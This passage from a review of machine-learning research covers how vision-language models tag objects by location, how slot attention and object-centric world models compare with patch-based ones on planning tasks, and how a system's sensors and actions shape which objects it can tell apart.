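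The researchers tested this by showing the model four objects in a 2 × 2 grid and asking for the colour of a particular shape. They computed the average difference between the attention keys of patches at two locations, then added it to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's. The swap of France and Thailand used the same arithmetic. When they made the edit in the layers that retrieve colours and shapes, the model usually gave the other object's colour.

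Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found location tags in the activity at words too. They placed each object at 16 positions in an image and recorded the activity at the object's name in a question such as "Is there a dog?" For each object, they subtracted its average activity over all positions, which left a vector for each position, and then averaged these vectors over many objects. They tested the result on real photographs by editing the activity at an object's name to indicate the opposite side of the image and checking whether the model reversed its answer about left and right.

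Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, studied where such tags come from. They showed five models images of three items in a row and asked questions such as what colour the square to the left of another square was. A probe trained to read an item's place in the row from its own patches also gave clear readings on the background patches above and below it, so each item seemed to sit in a vertical strip of similar tags. Swapping the whole strips containing the left and right squares reliably changed the answer, but swapping only the squares' own patches did not.

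This seems to conflict with the results of Assouel and colleagues, who edited only the patches on the objects. The results probably differ because the models were asked different questions. A model can find the colour of a named shape using only one place in the image, whereas the layout of the background could help it decide which object is to the left of another.

The language model can create these tags as well as the vision encoder. When the researchers removed order information from the image vectors, accuracy fell but stayed above chance, and the language model created its own tags in its middle layers. Swapping the squares' patches alone was then enough to change the answer. The researchers also tried to correct mistakes on real photographs by strengthening the order signal across the whole image.

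Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, traced the signal back to the position code, which marks where each patch is in the image. (Kelly Cui led the study of the strips, and Enhao Cui led this one.) They reversed only the horizontal part of the code, without changing any pixels, so that a patch on the far left had the code for the far right. They then compared the models' answers with those the models gave when the image itself was flipped. The table below summarises the edits to vision-language models.

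| Study | Models | Edit | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assouel and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | Swap two objects' location tags | 93% to 99% success, depending on the pair of locations | Much less effective in earlier layers |
| Kang and colleagues | 11 models | Move an object's tag to the other side | Median of 64.6% of answers reversed | 29.5% with random vectors |
| Kelly Cui and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Strengthen the order signal | 40.2% of errors corrected | 9.6% with random directions |
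| Kelly Cui and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B | Strengthen the order signal | 54.5% of errors corrected | 13.1% with random directions |
| Enhao Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3-2B | Mirror the vision encoder's position code | 84.3% to 93.2% of answers match the flipped image | Shifting the code by half the image also reverses most answers |

The correction rates for Gemma and Qwen are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the strength of the signal separately for each image, but they report that the gains persisted when they chose the strength using some images and tested it on others.

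### Counting and searching among similar objects

The research on mechanisms grew out of failures by vision-language models. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, connected the models' poor performance on tasks like counting and visual search to the binding problem. Assouel and colleagues report that models in these tests made more errors when there were more objects and when the objects shared features, and that this pattern resembled human errors under conditions that interfere with binding.

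A typical test is to find a green T among green Ls and red Ts. A model that registers only "green" and "T" can't tell whether the target is there, because both properties also appear among the other letters. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) tested such searches with 20 to 50 objects. According to the paper, weaker models often default to answering that the target is absent, which inflates their accuracy on images without a target. Adding visual structure to the images raised the score on three-dimensional scenes from 0.80 to 0.86 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic.

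Assouel and colleagues related these errors to location tags. They asked Qwen2-VL-7B to describe the one object that a caption left out, and they varied how many features the objects shared.

| Objects | Few or no shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The model's activity represented locations less clearly when objects shared features. The researchers replaced the activity at the end of the caption with an average from the easier images, which recovered about half of the lost accuracy. They interpret this as evidence that degraded location tags are a key cause of the errors. But the average came from images in which the missing object was in the same place, so it supplied the correct location. The result shows that a clear location helps, but not how many of the original errors came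 from an unclear one. Since accuracy recovered only partly, some errors may arise later, when the model retrieves the colour and shape.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examined how shared features might cause interference. A network could have a separate code for every combination of colour and shape, so that its code for a green T is no more similar to its code for a green L than to its code for a blue X. Alternatively, it could build each code from reusable parts for colours and shapes, so that objects sharing a feature have partly similar codes. The similarities between codes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B fitted the reusable parts better, with a correlation of 0.93 compared with 0.63 for separate codes. During a search, the model's attention went mainly to wrong objects that shared a feature with the target. Reusable parts let a model represent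 new combinations, but they make similar objects easier to confuse.

People can avoid this confusion by attending to one object at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues found something similar in Molmo-7B, which its developers trained to write each object's coordinates before giving a count. As the model wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention focused on that object. When the researchers replaced the attention for one object with the attention for a later one in the model's usual order, the model wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. When they substituted the attention for an earlier object, the model did not start again from that object, which suggests that it keeps some record of what it has counted. The researchers also trained other models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, to write coordinates before counting. They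 report that this training eliminated binding errors and helped the models handle cases outside their training range.

Newer models do better on simple spatial questions. In tests by Kelly Cui and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question about rows of three items correctly and scored 88% on composite photographs, compared with 73% for Qwen2-VL-7B. But three items are far fewer than the 16 that caused errors in the caption task, and questions about left and right don't test counting or search. None of these studies tested the leading commercial systems of late 2026, so they don't show how common binding errors still are in the most capable models.

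Some errors on spatial questions also look like failures of binding, in which a model produces a relation without attaching it to the right object. Enhao Cui and colleagues found that in most of the remaining errors, models gave the same relation whichever object the question was about. For example, a model might say that the cup is left of the plate and also that the plate is left of the cup.

### Whether a tag represents an object

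For both text and images, language and vision-language models pair objects with their properties using tags that don't depend on what the object is. Researchers can change these pairings by adding and subtracting vectors. In text, the tags mostly follow the order of mention and sit on the words concerned, whereas in images they follow location, come mainly from the vision encoder, and spread into the background. The results of Kang and colleagues suggest that in the middle layers, the model adds an object's location in the image to the activity at its name in the text.

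These tags meet some of the requirements for object-level structure. They are reusable, since the same tags work for different tasks and objects. In text, they are also separable to a useful degree. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activity at one country with activity from another text, the answer for that country's person changed and the answer for the other person stayed the same. Separability is less clear in images, because the background still held much of the information about the order of two squares after their patches were swapped.

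A tag is weaker evidence that the model represents an individual object. The small network trained by Buzeta and colleagues used position to match colours to items correctly, but it never joined a colour to its shape. After training on pictures, it stored the colour at the word for the shape, which is closer to having a record of an object. That record still only needed to last for one question about an unchanging scene.

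Like the attention addresses in DINOv2, tags for places indicate where a thing is now. Unlike object files in people, they may not stay with it when it moves. The experiments described here don't test whether a tag follows its object. Researchers could test this with two identical squares that cross paths, by editing one square's tag before the crossing and asking about that square afterwards. If the edit affected the answer about the same square in its new place, the tag would be following the object. Kang and colleagues found similar tags in video models, but those tags record when something happens rather than which object is which.

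### How edits can mislead

Edits can show whether a network's answer depends on the information a probe finds, and can locate that information more precisely. A probe by Kelly Cui and colleagues read order almost perfectly from the squares' own patches, but swapping those patches showed that they weren't enough to determine the answer.

A failed edit does not show that a part of the network does nothing, because another part may supply the same information. The language model's own order tags had little effect while the vision encoder's tags were intact, and became important only after the researchers removed the vision encoder's tags.

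The layer chosen for an edit also matters. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted activity from a text whose answer was "pie", the model said "pie", but the inserted activity could have held either a pointer to the word or the answer itself. To distinguish these, they used a text whose answer was "cod", a word that didn't appear in the original text. The model did not say "cod" when they made the edit at the layer they were studying. This result would be expected if the activity held a pointer with nothing to point to. When they made the edit one layer later, the model did say "cod", because the activity by then contained the answer itself. If they had tested only the later layer, they would have mistaken a copied answer for a binding mechanism.

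Results from questions with two possible answers are especially easy to misinterpret, because an edit that merely disrupts the model can also reverse its answer. Feng and Steinhardt could largely rule this out because random vectors had almost no effect in their experiments. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, random vectors reversed 29.5% of answers, so disruption accounts for some of the 64.6% that real tags reversed.

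Enhao Cui and colleagues found the same problem with position codes. Suppose an image is 32 patches wide, with a cup in column 8 and a plate in column 24, counting from 0. Mirroring the codes puts the cup at 31 − 8 = 23 and the plate at 31 − 24 = 7, so the cup is now on the right. Shifting the codes by 16 columns, with wraparound at the edge, puts the cup at 24 and the plate at 8, which also reverses their order. The shift is therefore a poor control for images like this one, and its large effect doesn't show that mirroring only disrupts the model.

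Random rearrangements of the columns are more informative, because some keep the order of the two objects and others reverse it. Rearrangements that reversed the order changed answers 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points more often than those that kept it, so the models follow the order of the objects in the code. But rearrangements that kept the order also changed many answers, so part of the effect is disruption. A test with four possible answers helps to separate disruption from the effect of order, since disruption can also produce "on" or "under". When random rearrangements changed a "left" or "right" answer, the two Qwen models usually switched to the opposite side less often than chance would predict.

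## Comparisons of models with and without built-in object slots

The language and vision-language models in those experiments learned their tags during training. Researchers can also build separate records, called slots, into a network and compare it with a network that has none. These networks have to find the objects in images, whereas the hand-built tracker that McMillen and Yilmaz tested got its list of objects from the simulator.

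### How slot attention works

Most slot models use slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. An encoder first turns an image into a set of feature vectors, each describing a small region. The algorithm then fills the slots as follows:

1. It draws each slot's starting values at random from one shared distribution.
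2. It scores every feature against every slot with a dot product, after learned linear transformations of both.
3. For each feature, a softmax over the slots turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The slots therefore compete, because a larger share for one leaves less for the others.
4. Each slot takes the weighted mean of all the features, with its shares as the weights.
5. A small recurrent network combines this mean with the slot's previous values to give its new values.
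6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat, for three rounds in the original experiments.

Suppose an image has three features, two from a mug and one from a bowl, and slots A and B start at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without the learned transformations and a fixed scaling factor, the first round gives these shares:

| Feature | Score with A | Score with B | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
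| Mug, (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Bowl, (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

For example, A's share of the first feature is e³/(e³ + e¹) = 0.88. A's weighted mean is [0.88 × (3, 1) + 0.88 × (2, 0) + 0.12 × (0, 2)]/1.88, or about (2.3, 0.6), and B's is about (0.5, 1.7). If the slots were set directly to these means, A's shares of the mug features would rise to 0.99 and 0.97 in the second round, and B's share of the bowl would rise to 0.90.

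Slots must start at random values because two identical slots would receive identical shares in every round and never separate. All slots start from the same distribution, so any slot can take any object, and a user can add slots after training. Locatello and colleagues compare slots to object files for this reason.

*When Slots Compete* (2026) describes the algorithm as a learned variant of soft k-means, a standard method for sorting data points into clusters. Nothing in the algorithm refers to objects, so the clusters match objects only if training makes the features of each object similar to one another. In the original version, a decoder produces a partial image and a mask from each slot, and the masked images must add up to the input, much as in the formal arguments where each object adds its own part to the image.

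Locatello and colleagues also found that having several slot vectors is not enough to separate objects well, and that the way the model fills them matters. They replaced slot attention with an ordinary network that produced its own set of slots, and measured how well each model's slots grouped pixels by object, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On simple rendered scenes, slot attention scored 98.8 and the replacement 60.4. On images of Tetris-like shapes, the scores were 99.5 and 25.1.

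### From C-SWM to the models of 2026

Slot attention describes what is in an image, but a world model must also predict what happens next. C-SWM, introduced in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models* (2019), made such predictions before slot attention existed. Its encoder produces one vector zᵢ per object. For each ordered pair of objects, a small network computes a message e(i, j) = f(zᵢ, zⱼ). Another network adds up the messages to object j and uses the sum, along with zⱼ and the action, to predict how zⱼ will change. As *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models* (2021) explains, training compares these predictions with encodings of real states, so the model never has to generate an image.

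C-SWM computes K(K − 1) messages for K objects, or 12 for four objects and 90 for ten, so doubling the number of objects roughly quadruples the work. It computes every message even if the objects are too far apart to affect each other, because it cannot determine in advance which pairs will interact.

Later models changed the encoder and the predictor. *Slot Structured World Models* (2024) kept C-SWM's message passing and used slot attention to find the objects. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) credits SlotFormer with replacing the message network with a transformer. Each slot then attends to every other slot, so the computation still grows with the square of the number of slots.

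*Latent Particle World Models* (2026) uses particles instead of slots. A particle describes a small part of the image by its position and appearance. A separate particle represents the background. The model infers a "latent action" for each particle, which represents how the particle moves from one step to the next. Latent actions can capture unpredictable events, such as a gripper moving or a new object appearing. A dynamics module then uses all the particles and their latent actions to predict each particle's next state.

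Quadratic growth in computation also affects models without slots. A transformer that keeps 196 patches per frame compares 196² = 38,416 pairs, while one that keeps six vectors compares 36. Slots therefore require more computation than a single state vector but much less than patches.

### Slots against patches

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compared slots with patches on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. A planner tries sequences of actions in the world model and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The baseline without slots, DINO-WM, predicts all 196 patch vectors that a frozen DINOv2 network produces for each frame. The other models group the same kind of vectors into four slots, and add one vector for the action and one for the agent's own state.

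| Model | Difference from the model above | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | No slots | 91.33% |
| OC-DINO-WM | Slots replace the patches | 60.67% |
| OC-JEPA | A different type of predictor | 76.00% |
| C-JEPA | Training also hides whole objects | 88.67% |

The first step, which isolates the effect of slots best, lowered success by 31 percentage points. A better predictor and a different training method recovered most of that loss. If each success rate covers three runs of 50 episodes, as the reported timings suggest, C-JEPA succeeded in only four fewer episodes than DINO-WM. It also planned much faster, taking 673 seconds for 50 episodes, compared with 5,763 for DINO-WM.

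The models had the same frozen visual network and predictors of similar size, but their training differed in two ways that favoured the slot models. DINO-WM trained for 10 epochs, because more did not help, while the slot models trained for 30. The slot encoder also had 100,000 training steps of its own, on a version of Push-T in which every object moved at random. Nam and colleagues did not give the patch model the new predictor or training method, so their results don't show how well it would do with them.

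*Modeling What Changes* (2026) controls for model size more carefully. Its object-based model predicts which objects will move, then predicts a change of pose for those objects only. It was 2.5 to 4.6 times as accurate as a dense model, which predicts the entire scene together, and had about a tenth as many parameters. In a control with matched parameters, most of the benefit came from leaving still objects unchanged. With five or eight objects, the object-based model's overall error matched that of a rule that nothing ever moves. For objects that did move, the model was no better than the rule. The comparison lacks a dense model that predicts changes instead of full states, a limitation noted in the paper, so the advantage may come from predicting changes rather than from treating objects separately.

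### Better and worse slots

C-JEPA's slots came from an encoder called VideoSAUR, which often splits one object between slots or mixes it with the background. To test whether matching slots to objects matters for planning, Nazirjonov and colleagues saved a different encoder, SlotContrast, at several stages of its training. They then trained the same kind of world model on the slots from each stage and measured its success on Push-T.

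Planning success rose with the quality of the slots. It correlated at 0.96 with a measure of whether pixels of the same object are grouped together, and at 0.94 with a measure of how well the slots' outlines overlap the true ones. The benefit levelled off once the slots were good. This is better evidence about slots than a comparison between unrelated models, because the predictor and planner stayed the same. But later stages of an encoder may also represent position or shape more accurately, so better separation may not be the only reason for the improvement. The study measured control, not prediction error, so it doesn't show directly that better slots make the future easier to predict.

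On a second task, in which a robot arm moves a cube, the relationship levelled off much earlier. The arm fills much of the image and dominates the quality scores, while the cube, which matters for the task, contributes little. The task is also less informative because random actions succeed 48% of the time, compared with 2% on Push-T.

To test robustness, Nazirjonov and colleagues changed the colours, sizes and shapes of objects after training. They compared the slot model with two models without slots, DINO-WM and LeWM, which summarises each image in a single vector. When object colours changed on Push-T, the slot model kept the highest success rate, while DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. All three performed poorly with a new background colour and failed when the objects changed shape, since a new shape responds differently to a push. On the cube task, the slot model and DINO-WM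 were about equally robust.

The planners had the same computing budget, but the models differed in more than their slots. The slot model used DINOv3 features, DINO-WM used the older DINOv2 features, and LeWM learned its features from the task's own data. Nazirjonov and colleagues do not give the models' sizes. They conclude that pretrained features seem to be the main source of robustness to changes in appearance. This fits the results, because DINO-WM has no slots and was far more robust than LeWM.

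Earlier studies also found limits to the robustness of slots. *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (Dittadi, Papa and colleagues, 2021) found that object-centric models usually coped with one object having an unfamiliar colour, texture or shape, but that results varied when a change affected the image in a less structured way. In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024), object-centric models handled unfamiliar images better than a standard convolutional network on one set of reasoning tasks, but even the best of them did markedly worse on more than half of the unfamiliar datasets.

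### Hiding or changing objects during training

C-JEPA's main innovation is to hide whole objects during training. The model sees a hidden object's slot only at the earliest moment, to identify the missing object, and must infer the rest of its history from the other slots. For example, if the T-block is hidden, the model might infer its path from the movements of the agent that pushes it. This is meant to teach the model how objects affect each other, instead of letting it continue each object's own motion.

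Nam and colleagues tested the effect of hiding object slots from a model, using CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Some questions are counterfactual, such as what would have happened without a certain object. With VideoSAUR slots, hiding up to four of the seven slots raised accuracy on counterfactual questions from 47.68% to 68.81%, and overall accuracy from 82.79% to 89.40%. The baseline had the same architecture and data and differed only in hiding no past slots. There was no baseline without slots, because the system that answered the questions requires them. With another encoder, SAVi, hiding up to two slots raised counterfactual accuracy from 41.10% to 60.19%, but hiding up to four lowered it to 34.06%.

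On CLEVRER, the benefit seems to come from hiding information in general rather than from hiding whole objects. Hiding a similar share of randomly chosen slot states instead gave 68.88% counterfactual accuracy, and hiding continuous blocks of slots and time steps gave 69.81%. On Push-T, when a quarter of the slots were hidden, hiding whole objects gave the highest success rate, at 88.67%, compared with 84.67% for random states and 55.33% for blocks.

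Nazirjonov and colleagues repeated the Push-T experiment with and without proprioception, meaning information about the agent's own state. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

| Slots | Proprioception | Nothing hidden | One slot hidden | Two slots hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
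| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |

Hiding slots helped only when the slots were poor and the model had proprioception. If hiding slots taught the model how objects affect each other, it should also have helped without proprioception. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that the model uses the agent's state as a shortcut for filling in the hidden slots. Their result casts doubt on the idea that C-JEPA's gain on Push-T comes from learning how objects affect each other, but it doesn't directly test the CLEVRER results, which involve more objects and no agent.

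Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, raise the more basic objection that hiding an object changes only the model's input, not the events themselves. Suppose a lamp always brightens when a hand pushes a mug. A model trained on such recordings might learn to predict the mug's motion from the lamp, whichever slots are hidden. Resani and Shi instead save the complete state of a simulator and run it twice, once with an action and once with a reference action, which is usually to do nothing. They then train the model to predict the difference between the two futures. The lamp is the same in both runs, so it can't explain the difference.

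One experiment shows that slots alone don't ensure that a model assigns an effect to the right object. The artificial world had four objects and three irrelevant variables, each with its own slot, and the irrelevant variables were correlated with the action during training. A model that had to assign each action to a single slot selected an irrelevant variable's slot in every test. After training on which slot changed first in paired runs, it selected the right object's slot in 99.95% of tests.

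Comparing paired runs also helped LeWM, a model without slots. When Resani and Shi added the new training objective, the model's error in predicting the effects of actions was 28.4% lower than that of a control trained on the same runs without comparing them. Training from scratch with this objective made ordinary predictions less accurate, but fine-tuning an existing model did not. A model can therefore learn more about what its actions cause without having a separate vector for each object.

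### Segmentation instead of slots

Slot attention has to discover objects without labels, while segmentation models learn from images in which objects are already outlined and can then outline unfamiliar objects in new images. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue that segmentation models have largely achieved slots' original goal of isolating objects. They compared both kinds of model on MOVi-C and MOVi-E, two sets of computer-generated scenes with up to 10 and 23 objects respectively.

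| Method | Type | MOVi-C grouping | MOVi-C outlines | MOVi-E grouping | MOVi-E outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | Slots | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| Dinosaur | Slots | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-Dinosaur | Slots | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | Segmentation | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | Segmentation | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

HQES learned from only 151,000 images, so its lead doesn't depend on an enormous dataset. That lead is larger for outlines than for grouping, which suggests that slots often cover roughly the right region but have inexact edges.

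Rubinstein and colleagues then tested whether isolating objects helps an image classifier ignore misleading backgrounds. They cut out each candidate object, placed it on a grey background, and had CLIP classify the cut-out most likely to be the main object. They chose that cut-out using either the correct label or the confidence of several classifiers. The table shows accuracy on three tests, with the Waterbirds figure covering only the worst-performing group of images.

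| Masks | How the object was chosen | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole image | 83.6% | 91.9% | 17.6% |
| FT-Dinosaur | Correct label | 92.1% | 93.8% | 57.7% |
| HQES | Correct label | 96.0% | 95.2% | 68.0% |
| FT-Dinosaur | Confidence | 83.8% | 84.0% | 52.4% |
| HQES | Confidence | 86.8% | 88.6% | 60.4% |

The highest scores come from using the correct label, which no real system would have, to pick the cut-out that makes the correct answer most likely. Choosing among several cut-outs this way can raise the score even if the masks are poor. Rubinstein and colleagues present this method only as a way to test the masks separately from the choice of object. When they chose cut-outs by confidence instead, using masks lowered accuracy on ImageNet-9, but HQES still beat FT-Dinosaur on all three tests.

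Slot methods learn without labels, as infants seem to, and their defenders can cite this in their favour. Rubinstein and colleagues answer that infants also get information from movement and depth, so learning only from unlabelled still images isn't a realistic model of infancy either. They do defend slot researchers' use of object discovery as a test. Nobody knows the true variables behind a real photograph, so researchers have to check whether each slot contains one object.

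A stronger reply is that, besides outlining objects, a world model has to identify the same object in the next frame and predict what it will do. Video segmentation models such as SAM2 can follow an outline from frame to frame, but they don't predict the effect of a push. Some developers now combine segmentation models with object-centric world models. *Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy* (2026) trains its object encoder with guidance from SAM2 and then learns a world model on top of it.

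Rubinstein and colleagues argue convincingly that segmentation is the better way to outline objects. But a model trained on outlines learns how its labels divide up the world, so its success does not show whether a model trained only on prediction would divide it the same way. They also note that there is little evidence for other claimed benefits of object-centric learning, such as needing less data. The planning studies did not vary the amount of training data, so they do not test that claim.

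### Where slots fail

The user has to choose the number of slots. Nam and colleagues used seven for CLEVRER, where at most six objects are visible at once, and four for Push-T, which has three objects. They knew how many objects to expect and added one slot for the background. Someone building a household robot couldn't know this number in advance. If there are too few slots, several objects have to share one, and if there are too many, the spare slots may each represent only part of an object. *MetaSlot* (2025) proposes a way to avoid a fixed number, and *When Slots Compete* merges slots during training.

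Slots can also follow the wrong boundaries. According to *Differentiable Mathematical Programming for Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2022), slot attention often divides images by colour and texture, and so struggles with objects that match their background. In the cube task, SlotContrast put the robot arm and its shadow in the same slot. Grouping them is reasonable for prediction, since the shadow moves with the arm, but by Matthen's criteria the shadow isn't a material object or part of one. So even slots with clean outlines may group things differently from the way people do.

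Liquids and smoke are harder to assess because the comparisons described here used scenes of solid objects. These comparisons do not test the warning by Zidan and colleagues that slots assume a scene divides cleanly into entities. Suppose someone pours tea from a pot into two cups. One body of tea becomes three, and a stream briefly joins the pot to a cup. A model could keep all the tea in one slot, but that slot would have to describe several separate shapes. It could instead use a new slot for the tea in each cup, but it would need rules for when a slot begins and how tea passes between slots.

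Smoke that drifts in front of a mug affects the same pixels as the mug. A decoder could draw this scene by blending the colours from two slots, but the theorem by Brady and colleagues doesn't cover such shared pixels. Particles may suit smoke better than slots because many of them can move independently, but the model would still need to represent that they belong to the same cloud.

### Why a model without slots may still represent objects

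When better slots improve planning, this is evidence that keeping a separate record for each object helps a particular predictor on a particular task. Formal arguments about reusable parts give a reason to expect such a benefit. A model without slots may still represent objects. DINO-WM has no slots, yet it had the highest success rate in the Push-T comparison by Nam and colleagues, and probes have found some grouping by object in the DINOv2 features it uses.

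The way slots are computed makes the point more precise. Let O be the objects in a scene, F the patch features from all the frames so far, and S the slots computed from those features. The random starting values carry no information about the scene, so everything S reveals about O must come from F. By a standard result in information theory,

I(O; S) ≤ I(O; F).

The patches therefore contain at least as much information about the objects as the slots do. Slots can only make that information easier to use, by putting it into a few separate vectors. This argument covers models that share the same frozen features, but not LeWM, which learns its own features and might contain less information about objects.

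Good performance doesn't prove that a slot model represents objects separately, either. VideoSAUR's slots visibly mix the objects in Push-T, yet C-JEPA succeeded in over 85% of episodes using them. A direct comparison would test both kinds of model for separability, for example by changing the T-block's position in the latent state and checking whether the agent's predicted position stays the same until the two touch. Researchers would know which vector to change in a model with good slots, but in DINO-WM they would first have to find which patches hold the block's position and whether they can change it without disturbing anything else.

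## Comparisons that change a system's senses or tools

Slots change how a system organises the information it receives. Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and change that information, for example by adding a heat sensor, or change what the system can do, for example by removing an arm. If objects are regions where abrupt changes in several properties coincide, a system with fewer senses may find different objects. *Subjective physics* (Brette, 2013) uses "interface" to mean the sensors and possible actions that connect a system to its world.

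### Which states a system can tell apart

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word Umwelt for the part of the world that an animal can sense and affect. A bee and a person in the same garden therefore have different Umwelten. Ay and Löhr (2018), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, turned this idea into mathematics. In their model, the world is in some state w, the agent's sensors give a reading s that depends on w, possibly with some noise, and the agent's action a helps to determine the next state. Two states w and w′ are equivalent for the agent if no sequence of actions would ever produce a difference in its readings:

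P(s₁, s₂, … | w; a₁, a₂, …) = P(s₁, s₂, … | w′; a₁, a₂, …) for every sequence a₁, a₂, …

This sorts the states of the world into classes. A distinction is a yes-or-no question about the world whose answer depends only on the state's class. With n classes there are 2ⁿ distinctions, because the answer for each class can be yes or no. Two are trivial, since the answer to one is always yes and the answer to the other is always no. For worlds with infinitely many states, Ay and Löhr work directly with the set of distinctions, called a σ-algebra.

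They check the definition against two extreme agents. A passive observer has sensors but can't act, and it can still have an Umwelt because its readings may differ from one state to another. A blind actor can act but has no sensors, so it has no Umwelt. Its actions change the world, but only somebody else can detect the changes. Acting therefore helps a system divide up the world only if it can sense the results.

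Even a perfect model of everything an agent can observe may leave out real differences. Suppose a machine displays a random 0 or 1 at every step. In one state it picks each digit a step early and stores it, and in another it picks each digit just before displaying it. The digits are equally random either way, so an agent that only watches can't tell the two states apart. Ay and Löhr give a five-state example of this kind. They also prove that, under some technical conditions, there is always a model of the world's dynamics that uses only distinctions the agent can make and perfectly predicts the agent's sensor readings. A world model could therefore predict everything a system's camera will record and still lack a distinction that adding a hand would reveal.

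### A hot block and a cold block

Two equal blocks of the same colour touch along one face, and the seam between them is too fine to see. One block is hot and the other is cold. The hot block can be on the left or the right, and the blocks can be glued together or loose, so the world has four possible states.

A robot can push the left block along the seam. If the blocks are glued, both move, and if they are loose, we assume that the left one slides past the other. A push straight towards the right block would move both in either case, so the robot couldn't tell whether they were glued. The table shows what the robot can find out with different interfaces.

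| Interface | Classes of states | Distinctions | Apparent number of things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | All four states together | 2 | One |
| Heat camera | Hot on the left; hot on the right | 4 | Two, whether glued or loose |
| Ordinary camera and push | Glued; loose | 4 | One if glued, two if loose |
| Heat camera and push | Each state separately | 16 | Two by heat; one or two by motion |
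| Push without any sensor | All four states together | 2 | None |

The heat camera shows the glued pair as two objects because the parts differ in temperature, while a push shows it as one because the parts move together. Both methods are working properly, so which result is correct depends on whether the researcher defines "one object" as one temperature or one body.

The heat camera alone supports four distinctions, and so does the ordinary camera with the push. Two trivial distinctions are common to both, so the separate interfaces support six in total. The combined interface supports 16, so ten of its distinctions need both kinds of evidence. One of these is whether the hot block is on the left and able to slide by itself. This is a small case of binding, because it pairs a temperature with a movement.

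But a system that has both kinds of evidence may not combine them. Ay and Löhr point out that if one sensor shows that the world is in set A₁ and another shows that it is in A₂, then the world must be in both, yet the system may contain nothing that registers the combination. The formalism also doesn't specify how a system stores what it can distinguish, or whether it keeps a separate record for each block. The interface limits the objects a system could represent, and training and architecture determine how many of them it does represent.

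The classes also depend on how long the system watches. If glue conducts heat better than the thin gap between loose blocks, the temperatures of a glued pair will even out faster, and a heat camera that records for several minutes could detect the glue without a push. Different sensors can support the same distinction. Sliding a glued pair takes about twice as much force as sliding one loose block, so a finger with a force sensor could tell a glued pair from loose blocks in the dark.

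### What movement adds

Brette uses a robot with two microphones, which hears one sound source at a time, to explain the value of movement. If the robot can't move, all it can learn about the source's position is that one microphone's signal is a copy of the other's, delayed by a time Δ. An engineer could convert Δ into an angle, but the robot couldn't check the result, or tell left from right if someone had swapped the wires.

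Once the robot can turn its head, Δ changes with head position, in a different pattern for each source direction. For the robot, the direction is this pattern. It can test a prediction such as "if I turn this far, the two signals will match". If it also has access to its own turning commands, it can define one angle as twice another when making the turn for the smaller angle twice brings it to face a source at the larger one.

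Movement can separate causes that a single sensor mixes together. With one microphone, a sound may become louder because the robot turned its head or because the source became louder. Let S be the source's signal and a(θ) the fraction that reaches the microphone when the head is at angle θ, so that the recorded energy is a(θ)²S². If the robot turns at random, independently of the sound, the average of S² is the same at every angle. If the average recorded energy is then 8 at one angle and 2 at another, the ratio of 4 must come from a(θ)², however much the source varies. For the same reason, a robot has to vary its pushes to learn what they cause.

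Brette also compares the boundaries that different senses detect. At the edge of a cube, what the eye sees and what a sweeping finger feels both change suddenly. A sphere has a visible outline too, but a finger moving over it meets no edge. The outline depends on where the viewer stands, unlike the cube's edge, which is part of the cube. This complicates the idea that objects are where discontinuities coincide, since the sphere's outline is an important visual cue to a real object, yet a finger feels no matching change along the surface. To keep the idea, one would have to count the place where the finger loses contact with the sphere as the matching discontinuity.

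Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Perception*, tested whether a simulated agent could discover objects from its own movements, without labels. Its world was a flat grid of squares with random values, plus three objects of 20 × 20 squares, each with its own fixed pattern. The agent had a 3 × 3-square sensor and two motors to move it. After the agent explored a first scene, the researchers created each new scene by moving the objects to random places, where they could overlap. The background also had a 5% chance of changing each time.

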